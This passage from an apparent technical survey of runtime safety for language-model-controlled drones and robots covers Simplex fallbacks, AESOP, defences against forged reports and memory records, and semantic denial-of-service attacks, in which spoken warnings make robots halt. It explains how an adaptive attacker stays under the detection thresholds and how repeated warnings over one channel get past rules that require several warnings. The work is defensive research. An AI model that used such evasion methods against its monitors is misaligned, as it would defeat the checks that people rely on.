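| Network attacker, no defence | 6.6% | 3.13 times | 0% |
| Authentication, old data kept | 0.1% | 5.61 times | 0% |
| Authentication and fallback | 0.2% | 2.24 times | 93.3% |
| Schedule repair only | 6.9% | 2.33 times | 0% |
| Authentication and schedule repair | 0.0% | 4.14 times | 0% |
| Compromised perception module, physics checks, old data kept | 0.2% | 5.51 times | 0% |
| Compromised perception module, physics checks and fallback | 0.2% | 2.24 times | 93.6% |

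Authentication stopped the attacker from controlling the schedule, but the swarm lost 79% more packets than it did with no defence. The attack began almost immediately and never stopped, so the system had no new report to accept. Two and a half minutes later, the planner was still choosing sensors by their backlogs from the first round. Falsified reports may have done less harm because they were current and still had true figures for any sensors the attacker left alone.

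The fallback is a fixed scheduler that ignores the live report. It takes over when something has failed a check in more than 60% of the last five rounds, and gives control back only after three clean rounds in a row. Among the sensors a drone can reach, it favours those with the highest

$$\text{score}_n = (\text{rounds since the last visit to } n) \times (\text{last accepted backlog of } n).$$

A sensor with 20 packets that has waited six rounds scores 120, and one with 30 packets that has waited two rounds scores 60. The backlog may be badly out of date here too, but the drones keep their own record of visits, so a neglected sensor's score keeps rising until a drone visits it.

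With the fallback, losses fell to 2.24 times the clean level. This is better than with no defence, but the language model was not in control for 93.3% of the mission. The researchers never ran the fallback for a whole mission on honest reports, so it is hard to separate the remaining loss caused by old backlogs from that caused by the simpler scheduler. In a separate test with honest reports, a simple fixed scheduler lost 34.4 packets per mission, compared with 39.9 for the language model. Simple scheduling is therefore probably not the main problem, and it is unclear what the language model adds to this task.

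### Repairing the schedule without detecting the attack

The schedule repair in the table checks only where the drones go. One rule limits the combined number of visits to any two sensors. It never had any effect, because the attack changed which sensors the drones neglected without concentrating the visits. Under the other rule, no sensor may wait more than 18 rounds. If a schedule would break that limit, the program uses the flight plan and the visit record to move a drone to the reachable sensor that has waited longest.

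This rule changed the schedule in only 59 of 900 rounds and detected no attack. The attacker got the exact schedule about as often as before, but the average added loss fell from 85.0 packets to 53.2, a reduction of 37.5%. In missions without an attack, the rule caused a loss of 0.6 packets. It works much as a safety gate does, by limiting a harmful outcome whatever the cause. However, a designer has to know which outcome to forbid, and the rule would not stop an attack that hurt the mission without starving any sensor.

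The limit was set at 18 because no sensor waited longer than that in clean test runs. A limit of 14 would have caught more neglect under attack, but it would have forced repairs in 5.8% of clean rounds.

### What the swarm results leave open

Homaei and colleagues tested only one way of replacing rejected data, which was to keep using the last accepted report. Their results show that this works badly during a long attack, but they don't show that detecting attacks does harm in general. The system already calculates each sensor's expected path loss and energy, and could use those figures as replacements. The researchers suggest this for path loss but didn't try it.

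The backlog is harder to replace because new packets arrive at random. A program could start from the last accepted backlog, subtract what the drones have collected since, and add the average of 2.6 new packets per round. If a sensor had 9 packets and no drone has visited it for five rounds, the estimate would be 22. The true figure could be anywhere from 9 to 29, and the estimate gets less useful with time, but it would still show that the queue is growing.

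The length of the attack also matters. When the compromised perception module began sending false output a third of the way through the mission, a mission with the full defence lost 1.48 times as many packets as a clean one, and the fallback ran 57% of the rounds.

An attacker can also avoid triggering the fallback. Against the adaptive attacker, who stayed within the limits of every check, the fallback was active in 0.7% of rounds. The queue rule rejected fewer than one in ten of this attacker's reports, far below the rate that triggers the fallback. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these attacks but also make the fallback easier to set off, by accident or on purpose.

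The forged memory record didn't set off the fallback either, since the fallback ran no more often than in clean missions. Average losses were 0.95 times the clean level, so either the forged record changed only choices that made little difference, or the rule against neglect corrected the harmful ones. The results fit both explanations.

### The Simplex architecture

The swarm's fallback loosely follows the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Simplex pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, with a simple trusted one. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the trusted controller while the machine can still recover.

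*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses a set of recoverable states to define "too late". A state is recoverable if the trusted controller can take over there and keep the machine within the set from then on. A drone flying fast towards a wall one metre away hasn't hit anything yet, so its state is still safe, but it isn't recoverable because no controller could stop the drone in time.

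Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at speed $v$, can brake at $a$, and must stay 2 metres away. If $\Delta$ is the delay before a switch can take effect, and the drone doesn't speed up in the meantime, the advanced controller may stay in charge only while

$$d \ge 2 + \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\Delta.$$

A robot moving at 4 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, must make the switch at least 4 metres from the wall. If the decision module waits 1.5 seconds for a language model's output, that distance grows to 9.6 metres. The decision module is therefore normally a short piece of ordinary code.

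A command filter like the one described for the controller alters individual commands but leaves the planner's software in charge, whereas Simplex replaces the controller altogether. The replacement can be very limited. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an automatic system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, whose trusted controller can perform only one manoeuvre, a roll and pull-up. This controller can't complete the mission, but it doesn't need to. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about systems built on language models, whose general abilities no small verified controller could reproduce.

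Switching back needs a rule too, or the machine may flip between controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the trusted controller to stay in control for a minimum time, long enough for the machine to settle. The swarm's requirement of three clean rounds before switching back serves a similar purpose. However, the swarm switches into fallback based on the number of failed checks, not on whether it can still recover. This does no physical harm when the drones fly fixed routes and the worst outcome is lost data, but it would be a poor rule for a drone approaching a wall.

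Simplex also depends on its trusted parts running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller, so the guarantee is lost if an operating-system fault crashes the decision module. This is a practical reason to use the separate compartments that seL4 provides.

The trusted controller doesn't always need a proof of its own. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks steering groups of simulated F-16 aircraft occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions.

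As with the command filter, neither version helps if the measured state is false. A vehicle can also stay safe but become unable to complete its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most work of this kind checks for collisions and similar local dangers, and proposes also checking whether a command leaves enough budget to reach the remaining checkpoints.

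### Keeping escape routes open while a language model thinks

A robot can't detect every danger by measuring distance or speed. For example, a drone may be able to land on a roof that is on fire. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) introduces AESOP, a system that lets a language model judge such cases without endangering the drone while it waits for the answer.

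A fast detector first turns a description of the current scene into a list of numbers, as a retrieval store does, and compares it with scenes from earlier normal flights. It raises an alarm if even the most similar one is too different:

$$\max_i \cos(e_{\text{now}}, e_i) < c.$$

The researchers set $c$ so that about 5% of normal scenes would fall below it. On a small onboard computer, the detector's language model took 0.028 seconds per scene.

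An alarm doesn't mean danger, so a larger language model then decides whether to continue or to use one of a few recovery options, such as landing in a particular field. Meanwhile the drone's control software plans a route to each available option. All these recovery routes share the same commands for the first $K$ time steps, the longest the model should take to answer:

$$u^i_{t:t+K} = u^j_{t:t+K} \quad \text{for all options } i, j.$$

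The drone can carry out the shared commands without ruling out any option. In practice it slows down, which gives the model time.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the recovery area that the model chose. With a planner that kept recovery routes ready but did not account for the model's delay, it reached the area in 23% of scenarios. With one that looked for a route only after detecting danger, it did so in 15%. These figures measure whether the drone reached the chosen area, not whether the model chose well. In a separate text-based test with a flying taxi, GPT-4 called for a recovery in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

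Sinha and colleagues proved that the drone reaches the chosen area if the answer arrives in time and a recovery route exists at the start. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer. In the hardware timings, with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. At its average speed of 2.5 m/s, the simulated drone would fly about 8 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4. A real system would need a longer allowance and a default action for when no answer comes, which the paper leaves to future work.

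The researchers also flew a real drone meant to land on a red box. The drone went to a blue box when another drone was already on the red one, and hovered in a holding area when both were occupied. An unfamiliar keyboard on the floor set off the detector, but the language model correctly let the landing continue. These demonstrations show that the parts work together, but there are too few of them to estimate a failure rate.

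AESOP was designed for rare accidents, not attacks. In the hardware version, the language model read object names supplied by a detector, so the words on a sign had no obvious way to reach the model. The general method uses a vision-language model to describe the scene, and its description could include them. In both cases, the model can choose only from a list of approved recoveries, which limits the damage from a wrong answer. Somebody could still leave strange objects around to make the drone slow down repeatedly.

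AESOP's recovery routes can cross dangerous areas because its route planner lacks information about some hazards. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) addresses this with FORTRESS, which identifies and stores landing places and kinds of danger during normal flight. After an alarm, it can then plan around a hazard such as a construction site without waiting for a large model. In simulation, its recovery plans were safer and succeeded more often than AESOP's, and it also ran on a real drone.

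The fast detector doesn't transfer easily to every machine, either. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) tried it on a robotic crane, but the detector had trouble telling raw joint measurements apart, so the speeds had to be translated into words such as "slow" and "fast".

Even a correct alarm may not be worth acting on. *RESCUE* (2026) compares what happens when a robot in a given state continues, attempts a recovery, or stops and resets. One monitor, which detected lack of progress and had a nominal 5% operating point, led to worse results than never intervening. The difference was equivalent to about one extra reset for every twelve completed tasks.

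### Plausible warnings that make a robot halt

If a robot stops whenever it suspects danger, an attacker can disable it by making danger seem likely. Steinberg and Gal studied this with short spoken warnings in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (2026). A semantic denial-of-service attack gives the robot a believable reason to stop, rather than overloading a computer as an ordinary one does, so training a model to refuse harmful orders doesn't help.

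The experiment simulated a home robot with four models. At each decision, the model received a generated picture of a room, a household task and a transcript of what the microphone had heard, then chose one of 25 actions. The paper counts seven prompt defences, but one is the ordinary prompt, which trusts what the robot hears. The results below are for the five most effective warnings. "Disrupted" includes halting, calling a person for no reason, and acknowledging the warning without getting on with the task.

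| Instruction in the prompt | Robot halted, average of four models | Robot disrupted, range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 67.6% | 45–96% |
| Act only on a registered voice | 57.8% | 44–100% |
| Compare the warning with the camera image | 30.6% | 11–86% |
| Be cautious but don't halt | 24.2% | 25–100% |
| Reason through a list of checks | 22.0% | 14–100% |
| Ignore all audio | 11.7% | 5–98% |
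| Require three consistent warnings | 9.1% | 5–87% |

The registered-voice rule did badly because a model that reads a transcript can't recognize the speaker's voice. The instruction to ignore audio worked well on Gemini 3 Flash, which was disrupted in only 5% of trials. Qwen3-VL-32B halted in just 10%, but it acknowledged the warning in another 88%, and the task didn't advance in those trials either.

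The attack did not cause all of this disruption, and the defence itself seems to have caused much of it. Steinberg and Gal put the attack's net effect on Qwen under this prompt at 31.5 percentage points, which implies that the robot was disrupted in about two thirds of trials without an attack, though elsewhere the paper gives 59.8% as Qwen's highest rate without one.

Ignoring audio also makes the robot miss real emergencies. Under that prompt, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano responded to 0.6%. Steinberg and Gal conclude that every defence that reduced the attacks also suppressed responses to real hazards. This conclusion is less well supported than the disruption figures because the text gives no hazard-response rate for the ordinary prompt, so it is unclear how often the models responded to hazards without the defences.

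A rule that requires several warnings can be satisfied by warnings from a single channel, a weakness the table does not show. In separate tests, three different warnings halted the models in 79% to 98% of trials, compared with 38% to 74% for one warning. The models seem to have treated the warnings as independent evidence, although all three came through the same microphone. The rule should count separate channels, just as a vote among retrieved documents should count separate sources.

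These tests were simulations and covered only the model's decisions. Steinberg and Gal recommend defences outside the prompt, such as checking the speaker's voice before transcription or using hardware interlocks, but tested none. For the delivery robot, a physical stop button could be wired straight to the controller and always work. A spoken warning could cause a short pause while ordinary code checks the laser scanner and the motor's temperature. A bystander's shout would still stop the robot briefly, but so would an attacker's recording. If the recording played every few seconds, the robot would make no progress unless a person stepped in.

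### Handing over to a person

A person needs time to notice and understand an alarm, so the robot has to stay safe in the meantime. In the ship system from *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), an alarm starts a fallback manoeuvre that keeps the vessel safe until a human takes control. The system's detector compares scenes much as AESOP's does. In a small test with artificially edited images, it caught every hazard and raised false alarms on about 4% of normal frames.

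The system checks a frame every one or two seconds, so if the errors were independent, the crew would get a false alarm every 25 to 50 seconds. Neighbouring frames look alike, so in practice the false alarms would come in clusters with longer gaps between them. Even so, reports of users switching off their software agents' approval prompts suggest that a crew would switch off this alarm too. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row would reduce the number of false alarms but delay real warnings.

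The person also needs a way to take control that doesn't pass through the suspect system. Ramos Silva and Burke kept a human pilot's radio override independent of the language model. Their server also requires no confirmation code for emergency orders to land or return, so the safeguard against rash commands can't delay them.

A drone can't wait indefinitely for an operator to tell it what to do. Suppose it has nine minutes of battery left, the nearest approved landing site is two minutes away, and the designer wants two minutes in reserve. The drone can hover for at most five minutes after asking the operator. If the operator hasn't answered by then, it should fly to the site and land, on a route that doesn't depend on whatever failed the check.
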